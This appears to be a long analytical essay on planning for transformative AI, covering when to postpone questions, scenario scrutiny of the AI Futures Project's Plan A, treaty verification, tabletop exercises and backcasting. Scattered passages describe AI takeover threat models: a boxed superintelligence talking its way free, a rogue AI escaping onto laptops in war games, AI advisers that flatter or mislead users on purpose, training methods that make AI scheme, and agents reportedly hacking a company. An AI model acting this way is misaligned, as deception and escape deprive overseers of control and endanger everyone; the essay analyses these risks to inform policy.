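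For example, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI arrives soon, and a 90 percent chance that it arrives after people have done 20 times as much work on its risks. With logarithmic returns, another hour of preparation for the early case is worth 0.1 units, while an hour for the late case is worth 0.9/20 = 0.045. The next hour is better spent on the early case, even though it is nine times less likely. This matters for the just-in-time approach because a fast takeoff could bring late-stage problems within a year or two. Planners who postpone a topic because it comes late in the most likely scenario should check when it would come up in the fastest plausible scenario.

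### Which change comes first?

Which planning can wait also depends on what AI changes first. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares three possible orders. In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough suddenly leads to superintelligence. In a "turbocharged economy", AI first speeds up business and science, and people learn by trial and error to live with AI agents near human level. In "epistemics first", AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it becomes very capable at acting alone.

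| Order | The world when AGI arrives | Useful work now |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | Much like today's, with similar institutions | Preparing to automate safety research, and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | Richer but possibly in turmoil, with different groups in power | Legal and technical rules for AI agents, and a healthy balance of power between people |
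| Epistemics first | Better informed if things go well, or widely misled by its AI assistants | Groundwork for ambitious coordination, and ways to tell which AI tools people can trust |

In the silent case, planners could leave most other changes until superintelligence can help, but they would have very little time to get that superintelligence right. In the turbocharged economy, they could not wait for superintelligence before addressing unemployment or the concentration of power, because both would already have changed who makes decisions by the time it arrived. If AI first improves how people think and coordinate, planners could postpone some difficult agreements and should put less effort into plans that rely on how institutions make decisions today.

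A treaty-verification programme would fare differently in each case. In a silent intelligence explosion, governments would probably not see the need for a treaty until it was too late to build the verification equipment. In a turbocharged economy, they would have more warning, but there would be more data centres to check and more companies with money to lose. With epistemics first, AI might help rivals agree on terms, which would make them more likely to need the equipment. Work on negotiating positions could then wait for better AI, but the equipment might still have to be built beforehand.

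People who want to concentrate entirely on AGI are in effect betting on something close to the silent case. Forethought considers this a weak bet, because today's AI already seems close to the kind that could transform other areas and because technology rarely advances in large jumps. Later evidence is mixed. METR's October assessment of Anthropic makes it more plausible that companies will automate AI research before most other work. But AI companies' revenue grew much faster in 2025 than forecasters expected, so the wider economy has been changing too, and the actual order may be a mixture.

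People might also be able to change the order in which AI capabilities arrive. Forethought suggests speeding up AI applications that help people coordinate, or that make safety research easier to automate, so that they arrive before superintelligence. People would need to know which applications would help, and coordination tools could also help people collude or plan a coup. But if it worked, more of the later questions could safely wait.

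### Advice that comes too late or is hard to use

Punting is riskier for preparations that take more than thought. Let R be the date when AI can answer a question well, L the time needed to act on the answer, and D the date by which people must have acted. The question can wait only if

R + L ≤ D.

Suppose governments waited until early 2031, the central guess for the end of the early period, to ask AI whether and how to build verification equipment. If building it still took three years, it would be ready in early 2034. If they started building in December 2026, it would be ready at the end of 2029. One reader of the just-in-time argument raised the same lead-time problem for disease monitoring, physical defences against biological attacks, and political coalitions.

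R and D are also likely to be close together. AI that can do a hundred times today's strategy research could probably also speed up AI research, so the best advice might arrive just as takeoff begins. In a fast takeoff, that would be too late for preparations that take a long time.

People can cause delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that politicians and chief executives usually stay in their posts for years, and that replacing them can take months or longer. Whoever holds these posts when superintelligence arrives will decide what to use it for. They will rely partly on what they already know, since they may not have time to learn the background during an intelligence explosion. AI can write an excellent briefing in minutes, but a minister still has to read it, believe it and persuade colleagues.

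AI may also help more with some parts of planning than others. METR's estimate for Anthropic concerned well-specified tasks, whereas strategy questions are often vague, and people may not learn for years whether the advice was good. The just-in-time researchers expect that AI may learn to do research within an existing set of concepts before it can invent better ones. They would therefore start now on basic questions, such as what sort of thing an AI system is. Some of these questions may need many steps of thought in sequence. One reader was sceptical about this exception because such work is slow and hard to evaluate.

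Another difficulty is that the best AI systems might be available only to the leaders of AI companies or to a few people in one country. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that American and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. If this continued, a foreign ministry negotiating over AI might have much worse advice than the companies it was trying to regulate. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend changing procurement rules and training staff in advance, which would cost little compared with the value of having good advice a few months earlier.

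Even people with access need to judge whether the advice is good. An AI adviser might flatter its users, help a politician gain power at everyone else's expense, or produce convincing research that is wrong. A misaligned adviser might mislead its users on purpose. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could earn trust by making forecasts that people later check, and that this trust might extend to questions that are harder to check. The survey of AI forecasters is a reason to doubt that this would work for long-range advice. People also need a way to check whether they should trust an AI system without relying on its own answer, and they need it before they leave other questions to AI.

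Researching a question now may be useful even if AI will later answer it better, because the work could train the people who will have to judge the AI's answer. One reader compared this to hiring, which is easier for people who have done the job and know what good work looks like.

### Challenges that cannot wait for superintelligence

Some people go further than the just-in-time researchers and want to postpone everything except alignment. They argue that a misaligned superintelligence will take over and nothing else will matter, while an aligned one can solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for example, there is little point in spending much more on finding drugs by hand. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, which they expect to come late, although they want a few people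 to become experts in it.

But a challenge may arrive before any AI is good enough to deal with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse's clearest example is a group of people who use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country or an AI company. They expect this danger to come before the danger of AI itself taking over, because AI can more easily help people who already have some power than seize power alone. If the group succeeded, it would also control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could use that AI to restore the balance. The just-in-time researchers agree that nearer-term coups are among the questions to study now.

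A challenge may also arrive late but be solvable only early. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a deal in which the United States and China each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits of superintelligence, whoever builds it first. Before the race is over, a country might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them, but it loses that reason to share once it has won.

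A simple calculation shows how this opportunity could close even before anyone wins. Suppose each country values power by its square root, so that four times as much power is worth only twice as much to it. A guaranteed share s is then worth √s, while a chance w of getting everything is worth w. The country prefers the guarantee if

s > w².

If both countries think they have a 60 percent chance of winning, each will accept any share above 36 percent, so they can easily agree. If both put their chances at 75 percent, each wants more than 56 percent, and no deal is possible. Overconfidence on both sides could therefore end the chance of a deal while the race is still close. The calculation also assumes that each country trusts the other to keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse recognise that such trust would be very difficult to achieve, although AI might help.

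Precedents are another reason to act early. Countries are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many armed drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted almost 60 years with little change. The just-in-time researchers also allow for precedents, but are more inclined to leave space governance until later. The existing treaty's long life is fairly weak evidence against them, because hardly anyone could use resources in space during that time. A country that could suddenly build an industry there would have a much stronger reason to break the rules.

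One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposals might satisfy both sides. Governments could agree that nobody may send probes to settle other star systems, at least for a time or without wide approval. They could then leave the question of how to divide up the galaxies until superintelligence was able to help with it. But they would have to negotiate the ban before anyone was ready to launch, and they would need a way to detect violations.

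## What is gained by following a scenario through to its end?

The best argument for writing a long scenario is that it helps people work out roughly when they will need the answer to a question and what they must have built by then. They need to know both before they can leave the question for later. Anyone who sorts questions into "now" and "later" already has some story in mind about how events will unfold, and mistakes in that story are hard to notice until someone writes it down.

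### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) turns this argument into a test. Anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a concrete, plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, they ask what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a government in the story passes up an obvious chance to cheat, the writer has to explain why or change the story. Scenario scrutiny tests a single plan, unlike the Government Office for Science's scenarios, which explore many futures.

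A policy that fails the test probably has a serious fault, but passing is only weak evidence that a policy is good. The AI Futures Project compares the story to the blueprint and cost estimates that a building firm submits with its bid. A client who asks for them can reject unrealistic bids quickly, but still has to choose among the rest.

The group lists six kinds of fault that the exercise can expose:

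| Fault | Example | What the author has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable values without content | "Democratic, multinational" development of AGI | Who builds it, and who decides what |
| A bad analogy | Retraining workers, as after earlier automation | Which jobs AI could not also do |
| An unexamined goal | Beating China to AGI | What the winner does next |
| Actors who ignore their incentives | A treaty on AI safety | How each country would try to break out of it |
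| Inconsistency | A pause that nobody can verify | Who builds the means of verification, and when |
| Missing the main problem | Liability law | What the law changes once a race is on |

The group quotes Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, on the race with China. Suppose the United States builds AGI first, and an alarmed Chinese government starts a crash programme that will catch up in a year. The United States then has a year and millions of AGIs. It could sabotage the Chinese programme, seek a ban on rival systems and enforce it with air strikes, license its AI to China, or enjoy rapid growth until the Chinese systems arrive. Each option needs different preparations, and the last hardly needs a lead. In rolling-horizon planning terms, "win the race" is a terminal value that nobody has calculated. Until a government has chosen an option, it cannot say how large a lead it needs or how much safety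 it should give up for that lead.

The liability example is set in the world of AI 2027. An American company, OpenBrain, is using a system called Agent-4 to speed up its research 50-fold, without knowing whether the system is aligned. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain can keep using Agent-4 and risk losing control of it, or shut it down and give up its lead. If Congress had made AI developers pay for any harm their systems cause, whether or not they were careless, the law might have prevented some risky public releases, but OpenBrain would still face the same choice. The threat of a lawsuit also does little to deter a company from risking harm so severe that no working courts would remain.

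A supporter of liability could answer that this is the wrong story. If the main danger is criminals misusing public models, the courts will still be there afterwards, and liability could do a lot of good. The AI Futures Project accepts this, and also that liability might be a useful part of a larger package. For a modest policy like this one, it suggests finding a story in which the policy makes a difference, then asking how likely that story is and how much the author had to change the most likely story to reach it. The two sides then know that they disagree about which future to expect, although the exercise doesn't settle who is right.

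The question about equilibrium has a weakness too. One reader objected that national leaders often act out of pride or on a whim, citing American tariffs and export controls. A public insult from a rival might change a country's policy without changing its interests. The group allows for actors who misjudge their interests or fail to coordinate, as long as the author explains why. But an author who has to justify every irrational act will probably include too few.

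### A preparation that had to start earlier

The group's own drafting is the best evidence that working through a scenario's later stages can change present priorities. In the scenario that became Plan A, the group wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. It then realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without verification technology, and that much of this technology did not exist. It added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", named after the American crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines, to an earlier part of the story, and changed what it recommends doing today.

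Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the technology would take one to two years to get ready. Plan A's deal starts in 2029, so work could begin in 2027 and still finish in time. But Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, before the deal in his own scenario. On that forecast, even a two-year programme would have to start immediately, and a three-year one would already be too late. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

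This is a single case, reported by people who recommend the method. An arms control specialist might have asked about verification on the first day, without writing a story. The writers also did not have to look very far ahead to find the problem, because the pause in their draft came well before superintelligence. The case supports continuing a scenario past the automation of coding, but not necessarily as far as 2040.

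A better argument for continuing further is that it shows what could happen if the deal fails. Under Plan A, companies keep building data centres while the deal limits how they use them. If the deal collapsed after a few years, the race would start again with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls the accumulated chips "dry tinder". In Lawfare's *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040* (2026), a podcast interview, Kokotajlo guesses that 10 times the computing power would make AI research about 3 times as fast, and 100 times would make it 10 times as fast. This is close to the square-root relation that Cotra assumes for experiments. If the step from automated research to superintelligence would have taken a year before the deal, it would take about five weeks with research running 10 times as fast.

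Plan A therefore calls for both governments to have switches that can destroy the new data centres if the deal fails. As a cruder alternative, the United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could easily seize them. Governments would have to settle this before construction, because finished data centres can't be moved. Kokotajlo says that Plan A could work without this safeguard but would be riskier. An author who ended the scenario when the two countries signed would have no reason to think of this safeguard, and might recommend a treaty that made an eventual race faster.

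### How long can a delay last?

In Plan A, the two governments locate nearly all existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They let AI improve until it matches top human experts in the mid-2030s, then hold it at that level while AIs and human researchers work on alignment. Alexander describes three limits on how long such an arrangement can last, and they determine much of the schedule.

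The first is that treaties decay. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the authors' own analysis gives the deal about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, about 6 percent, the chance that the deal still worked after T years would be

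0.52^(T/10).

| Years since the deal began | Chance that it still works |
|---|---|
| 5 | 72% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 20 | 27% |
| 50 | 4% |

A deal that began in 2029 would have about an even chance of lasting until 2040. The risk of collapse could fall over time, though. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* points out that in the scenario, reliable lie detection eventually makes agreements more stable, because anyone who wants to cheat needs an excuse for refusing a test. If that happened, a longer delay would be safer than the table suggests, but this depends on another guess about technology in the 2030s.

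Hidden chips set the second limit. Plan A estimates that inspectors could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. It assumes that China secretly uses the remaining 1.5 percent of its stock to develop military AI, and calculates that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way. As a rough check, Kokotajlo's rule of thumb implies that research with 1.5 percent of the computing power would be seven or eight times slower. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, a year after the deal began, so a secret project might need until 2036 or 2037 to get there. It would probably take longer, because China has fewer chips than the United States and a secret project would struggle to get more. But Plan A also requires companies to publish their research, which the secret project could copy. Kokotajlo accepts that the open projects should go more slowly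 for this reason.

The third limit is that hardware and algorithms keep improving, so training a dangerous AI takes fewer chips each year. Suppose it takes a million chips today and the number halves every year. It would take about 1,000 chips after 10 years and one chip after 20. If the number fell by two-thirds every year, it would take about 17 chips after 10 years. Once a university laboratory has enough hardware, inspectors can no longer tell whether anyone is cheating. Alexander expects this to become a serious problem within a few decades unless governments intervene in ways that he thinks could look authoritarian or slow the whole economy.

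He adds that the risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers also accumulates while people wait for AI that might help prevent them. He thinks this consideration alone would allow a slightly longer delay than the other three, but still one of decades rather than centuries.

Alignment research is a consideration on the other side. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would almost certainly be too short for it, and even a decade would probably not be enough for humans alone. With a billion aligned AI researchers thinking 100 times as fast as people, he thinks a few years could plausibly be enough. To use such researchers before the deal fails, governments have to let AI reach expert level fairly soon. This is largely why the authors prefer Plan A to Plan S, which freezes AI capabilities. If they expected a freeze to last a century, they would have much less reason to keep developing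 AI in the meantime. So a choice governments would face in 2029 depends on how the deal is likely to end.

The same reasoning can also lead to a different plan. In the comments on the AI Futures Project announcement, one reader proposed destroying many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. If the deal then failed, countries would need perhaps 10 to 20 years to rebuild before they could race again. An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. But he worried that 100,000 hidden chips, which would give a country little advantage under Plan A, could give it a large one if few other chips existed. The reader thought that spies would probably discover such a project and that other countries would then bomb it. They disagree about espionage and politics in the late 2030s, which neither can foresee well. According to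 Alexander, the authors would recommend a faster or slower schedule if their calculations changed.

### Odds and objections

Plan A gives itself, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Friedman reports that individual authors' estimates range from 3 to 15 percent. Kokotajlo raised his estimate from 15 to 18 percent after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and lowered his estimate for doing nothing from 30 to 20 percent. He sees about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt Plan A.

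If the 5 to 20 percent is only the chance of reaching a deal, the chance of a deal that also survives ten years is about 3 to 10 percent. That is still above the 2 percent that would justify the verification programme in the earlier example. The value of preparing also depends on how many preparations would help in other futures. Equipment for verifying limits could serve many kinds of treaty, whereas a data centre in Mongolia makes sense only under something very close to Plan A.

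Friedman's main objection is that a scenario cannot test a policy if its author assumes the political change that the policy needs. The group's own standard is that every actor should follow its incentives, but Plan A exempts the American government. The story can therefore show what might happen if the United States wanted such a deal, but gives little reason to think that it would want one. Kokotajlo answers that people in Washington know what is politically feasible now, but are bad at predicting what will be feasible after AI has changed the world. That is a good reason not to treat their doubts as decisive, though it is not evidence that opinion will move towards Plan A.

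Critics have already changed Kokotajlo's mind about part of Plan A, in which the United States introduces hardly any serious regulation before the deal with China. He now wishes the scenario had the United States regulate its own companies first, because China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already accepted some of the burdens. Early regulation would also help if takeoff began during the negotiations. A general call for cooperation with China would not have put these steps in order, so nobody could have noticed that the order was wrong.

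Another objection is that Plan A underrates algorithmic breakthroughs. One reader of the announcement argued that researchers might discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, in which case limits on large data centres would achieve little. This reader wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research, as they do for nuclear weapons research, and so rejected Plan A's requirement to publish AI research.

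An author replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he was open to tighter restrictions if governments could reduce that problem. Other commenters noted that Plan A also includes regulations to slow algorithmic research, and that two governments sharing a secret algorithm could each run it without the other knowing. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one person replied that sudden improvements have rarely worked with far less computing power than the leading systems use, but would worry more if there were reason to expect people to put much more effort into finding one under Plan A.

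The past record may be a poor guide to Plan A, which by the mid-2030s has billions of AI systems at the level of top experts, many of them doing research. They would work on approved subjects in closely monitored data centres, which reduces the risk, but the plan's safety would then depend on how well people supervised them.

One critic tested that supervision in a short story. An Indian company publishes a paper on training data that makes its AI more pleasant to use. Some academics suspect the data also makes the AI smarter, and that the paper leaves out important details. The American regulator's 200 staff are also dealing with complaints about biased models and a data centre that is harming fish. By the time the regulator makes progress with its Indian counterpart, a European company and two American ones seem to have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest the method may make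 AI systems more inclined to scheme. The regulator needs another month to reach the president, who is busy with a war. The critic concluded that rules of this kind could not slow progress by more than a factor of two, and that governments would be better at controlling chips and factories.

Romeo Dean, a co-author of Plan A, reportedly accepted on a podcast that regulation, and not just openness, must account for much of the slowdown in algorithmic progress. This makes the regulator's speed very important. The critic found the problem in less than a page, by asking what would happen over a few months. Plan A describes 14 years at much greater length, so working through one period closely can be worth more than adding another decade.

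### Letting players choose the next step

An author working alone decides what every government and company in a story wants, and may overlook a move that would ruin the plan. In a tabletop exercise, different people play the governments, the companies and the AI systems, and each chooses what to do next. The AI Futures Project values these exercises because players who pursue their own goals produce a story that is roughly in equilibrium.

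The group has run about 100 of these exercises. Most begin a few months before AI automates AI research and cover about a year in six or seven turns. Usually the United States and China race each other, American companies race among themselves, and the president struggles with the companies for control. Other countries are slow to notice what is happening. By the end, superintelligence exists, and people have handed AI systems so much responsibility that misaligned ones could easily take over. In one game, AI systems at several companies warned that they might not be able to align their successors and recommended a pause, but the chief executives told them to go faster.

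About ten exercises instead began with an informal agreement between the United States and China to try something like Plan A. These went much better on average, but some still ended badly. In about two, governments limited computing power without making research transparent. Alignment research made little progress for several years, a new American administration removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. In another, researchers solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with China's leader.

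Three or four of the 100 games ended in much the same situation. A rogue AI had escaped and was moving between collections of laptops. In response, governments had shut down most data centres and begun to rebuild AI slowly and openly. Meanwhile, the United States, China or both were running a secret project on smuggled chips. Kokotajlo could not say how this would turn out, because the players ran out of time. An exercise also has to stop somewhere, and one scheduled for an afternoon may stop just as the most useful part begins. The organisers could start a new game from that situation, which would take less work than writing another scenario.

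The games can reveal a move that nobody had considered, or show that a plan gives one side a strong reason to break it, but they cannot show how likely an outcome is. If three of ten Plan A games failed, a 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 7 to 65 percent. Even that range assumes the games are a fair sample of possible futures, which they are not, because the same group chose the rules and the starting point. The group also used some of the standard games as research for AI 2027, so the resemblance between those games and the scenario does not independently confirm it. The person playing the AI systems decides whether they are aligned, so the number of AI takeovers partly reflects what the players already believed.

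RAND has held exercises on AGI using its "The Day After" format, which it developed for nuclear crises. Players act as senior American officials in a future crisis, then return to the present and discuss what the government should do to prepare. The organisers write the crisis in advance, so players are sure to reach it before the session ends. But such an exercise doesn't test whether events would lead to that crisis, as the AI Futures Project's games are at least meant to do.

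Players can also find a danger that planners then ignore. Kokotajlo gives the example of a war game Japan held before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The person playing the Americans had their fleet wait to the north and destroyed much of the Japanese fleet. The planners dismissed the result because they thought the Americans would not know the Japanese were coming. The Americans did know, and Japan lost the battle. The planners could have searched those waters more thoroughly even if they thought an ambush was unlikely.

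## Can the end be planned for when the path is unknown?

Anyone writing a scenario forward from the present has to work through every step before reaching the end. Some authors skip most of the steps. They think people can know something about where a takeoff leads, and plan from that, without knowing how it gets there.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued the opposite, that once something smarter than people drives progress, "our models must be discarded". Animals, he reasoned, adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. In his view, minds that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would differ from people as much as people differ from animals. Vinge thought science-fiction writers had noticed this early, because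 their most careful extrapolations ended in the unknowable. When he asked himself what would happen a month or two after such minds emerged, he could only compare it to the rise of humankind.

He was more willing to give a date. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a range that ends in about four years.

Yet Vinge also made predictions about what lay beyond this limit. He thought human extinction was possible, and that people could not keep a superhuman mind locked up. He compared such a mind's situation to being confined to your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. Ten years of your thinking would take about five minutes of their time. Vinge had little doubt that you would eventually give them some helpful advice that also set you free. He predicted the escape without knowing how it would happen,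 and his critics later used the same kind of reasoning against him.

In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Finney, Hanson and others debated whether people could understand such beings at all. The participants included Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

### Predicting the winner without the moves

In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what he expects to see if he believes that Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, is better than some other grandmaster. He expects Kasparov to win, but the belief doesn't help him predict moves, because he would guess whatever move looked best to him, whichever player was moving. In a second example, a friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can predict that the car will end up at the airport without being able to predict a single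 turn.

The rating system that chess players use shows how large the difference can be. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

With a gap of 800 Elo points, the stronger player's expected score is 0.99. If a spectator has an even chance of guessing each of that player's moves, the chance of guessing 40 in a row is 0.5^40, or about one in a trillion. The result is still easy to predict because so many different games end in a win for the stronger player.

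Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, apply this reasoning to AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think it is hard to predict when someone will build superintelligence, but easy to predict that everyone would die if it were built with anything like today's methods. Vinge held almost the opposite view, since he gave a date but doubted that anyone could foresee what came after it.

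If they are right, a government can decide to prevent superintelligence without first settling on a forecast, and they recommend an international ban. Equipment for verifying a treaty would then be valuable whichever company was in the lead, but whether it was ready in time would still depend on how soon superintelligence could be built.

### Testing the analogy

Chess has fixed rules, and everyone agrees what counts as a win. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* contrasts Kasparov with a pinball machine, where anyone who knows the odds of each bounce can prove that the ball will reach the bottom. To predict Kasparov's result, the commenter argues, you also need to know that he is trying to win. If he were trying to let a child beat him, the same skill would make his defeat almost certain.

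The argument about superintelligence therefore needs a premise about what the AI aims at. Companies reward an AI for its behaviour during training and do not choose its aims directly, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to end up with aims that nobody intended. Whatever those aims are, more resources would probably help the AI achieve them, and being switched off would prevent it from doing so. This lets them predict a conflict without predicting the AI's aims.

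The premise is weaker for an AI whose aims are limited, or for one that cares about people imperfectly but enough to leave them alone. One critic asked whether the AI would have goals at all, and what winning would mean. An AI could win by gaining more resources than people or by killing everyone, and the results for people would be very different. The critic thought the argument was more like claiming that the climate of 2100 is easier to predict than the climate of 2040.

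Let c be the chance that a superintelligence has aims that conflict with human survival, and w the chance that it would win such a conflict. The chance of catastrophe from that system is

c × w.

The chess analogy supports only a high value for w. If w is 99 percent, the chance of catastrophe is about 94 percent when c is 95 percent, and about 5 percent when c is 5 percent. So two people can agree about chess and still disagree about whether the outcome is easy to predict. More systems would raise the risk. If ten developers each built a system with an independent 5 percent chance of dangerous aims, the chance that at least one system had such aims would be about 40 percent. However, the other systems might help people stop it, and systems trained in similar ways would probably share their faults.

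Even w depends on the starting position. One player took on Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, after removing its queen, and lost only one game in ten. People would control the power stations, factories and armies at the start of a conflict with AI. But unlike the chess player, they might give their advantage back. In most of the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, people had handed AI systems so much responsibility by the end that misaligned ones could easily have taken over.

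Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and, as the title indicates, does not think it has settled the matter. A government may be able to prepare anyway. Someone who puts c at only 5 percent could still want the option of a treaty, because 5 percent is a very high chance of extinction. Whether to sign a permanent ban is a harder decision, because a ban would also give up whatever good superintelligence might do. The difference between 5 and 95 percent could therefore change the answer.

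### Working back from a chosen future

Yudkowsky and Soares start from an end they want to avoid. Planners can also start from one they want to reach, then work back to the present to find out what would have to happen on the way. This method, called backcasting, grew out of energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Canadian researcher John Robinson named it in 1982. His 1990 paper, *Futures under glass: a recipe for people who hate to predict*, proposed a general version for changes over the next 20 to 100 years.

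*Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024) lists the steps of Robinson's method. The table applies them to treaty verification, with invented targets and dates.

| Step | Applied to verifying a limit on AI |
|---|---|
| Determine the objectives | Find out what two rival governments would have to do, and by when |
| Specify goals, constraints and targets | By the end of 2032, each can check nearly all of the other's large data centres without learning its commercial secrets |
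| Describe the present system | Count the chips, find out who owns them and test what inspectors can measure |
| Specify outside variables | List what the planners cannot control, such as elections and progress in algorithms |
| Analyse scenarios | Allow a year for installation, a year for joint trials before that and three years for development before that, so work starts by the end of 2027 |
| Analyse impacts | Check the cost, the side effects and whether the result meets the goal |

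None of these steps requires believing that a treaty is likely. The planners are asking whether they could reach the goal and what it would take. If the schedule showed that development should have begun in 2024, they would have to choose a later date, a faster method or a different goal.

Kishita and colleagues recommend backcasting when present trends lead away from the goal and only a structural change would reach it. They think prediction depends on some stability in the system. In Höjer and colleagues' method, planners set a goal and backcast only if ordinary planning could not reach it. A verification treaty calls for backcasting by this test, because companies and governments will not produce one if they carry on as they are.

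The backward path is often the weakest part of backcasting. *Transition Scenarios via Backcasting* finds few specific instructions in the literature for constructing it. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy (2006), in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation*, observe that the results often have little connection to current policymaking. They suggest ending with an exercise that starts from the decision-makers' values and uses them to choose between policies.

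One partial remedy is to plan backward from the end and then check the result by forecasting forward. The futurist Andy Hines describes a project that started with scenarios for 2090 and worked back to 2060 and then to 2035. The team then forecast from 2035 to 2060 to see whether the two accounts matched. Another remedy is to repeat the backward planning in different scenarios. In a European project that Kok (2011) analysed, stakeholders built a timeline in each of four scenarios and so identified many obstacles and opportunities. For AI verification, even two scenarios would be informative, because the five-year schedule in the table might work in a slow takeoff but would fail if the takeoff began in 2028.

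Backcasting also suits energy planning better than planning for takeoff. Energy planners often look 40 or 50 years ahead because replacing power stations and grids takes that long, and they know roughly what people will use electricity for. In a takeoff, AI could change how long each step takes, and even what people want from the plan, while the plan is under way.

### Aiming for a waystation

Backcasting requires planners to choose a future, and few people have described a good one for the world after superintelligence. Will MacAskill, a moral philosopher, told 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue what that good society looks like". He also does not want planners to design one. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* he points out that earlier generations were confident about their ideal societies, many of which now look appalling.

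He also rejects the opposite approach of solving the most urgent problems one at a time without any larger aim. A takeoff would bring many huge problems at once, so people would need a way to rank them. For example, they would have to decide whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down and use the time to become wiser and safer.

MacAskill proposes aiming for viatopia, "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". Society could do this without knowing the whole path, much as a teenager without career plans can still get a good education. In rolling-horizon terms, viatopia is a terminal value for a plan whose later stages nobody can describe.

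His provisional list of what such a society would need starts with things that help with almost any goal:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technology
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

He adds conditions that would help people choose well, such as keeping many futures possible, giving people the means and the desire to reflect on their values, and letting better arguments win over time.

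Keeping options open is not enough, because later generations must also choose well. Suppose that one of three kinds of society is best and nobody today can tell which. If people pick one at random and build it, they succeed a third of the time. If they aim for a waystation instead, they succeed only if the best option stays open and later generations choose it. If the best option has an 80 percent chance of staying open and later generations then have a 60 percent chance of choosing it, they succeed 48 percent of the time. If the chance of choosing it is only 40 percent, they succeed 32 percent of the time, slightly less often than by guessing now. *Why Viatopia is Important* attributes a slightly different definition to MacAskill, a world in which society *can* guide itself to a near-best outcome, but such a society could still choose badly and fail.

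Aiming for viatopia and solving urgent problems one by one would probably lead to different decisions about the ban on probes to other star systems that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested. Nobody can launch such a probe today, so the problem isn't urgent, but a single launch might close off options permanently. In many other cases, the two approaches would lead to the same action, such as supporting verification equipment, which would help prevent a dangerous race now and improve governments' ability to cooperate later.

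People also have to judge some things about the destination before they can describe the waystation. The same reader proposed competitive markets, with laws against monopoly and taxes on activities that harm others. Another replied that a market can be perfectly efficient while one person lives well and billions are miserable, so the proposal would work only with redistribution, which might have to be radical. The first reader agreed that redistribution mattered, but how much to redistribute is one of the questions viatopia was supposed to leave for later. MacAskill's own list has a similar tension, since it includes both keeping options open and making the new institutions hard to overturn.

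### When aligned AI is not the end

Many plans treat aligned AI as an intermediate goal, or even as the final one. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that a scenario ending with aligned AI stops too soon.

They start by observing that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create them and pass them on. This gives people influence that does not depend on their votes or legal rights. If AI can do the same work better and more cheaply, each of these institutions can manage with fewer people and has less reason to listen to them.

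This can happen without any AI rebelling. Each manager who replaces a committee with an AI system may be making a sensible decision. Suppose firms that keep people in charge start with half the market and shrink by 5 percent a year relative to firms that do not. Their share would fall to about 26 percent after 20 years and 7 percent after 50.

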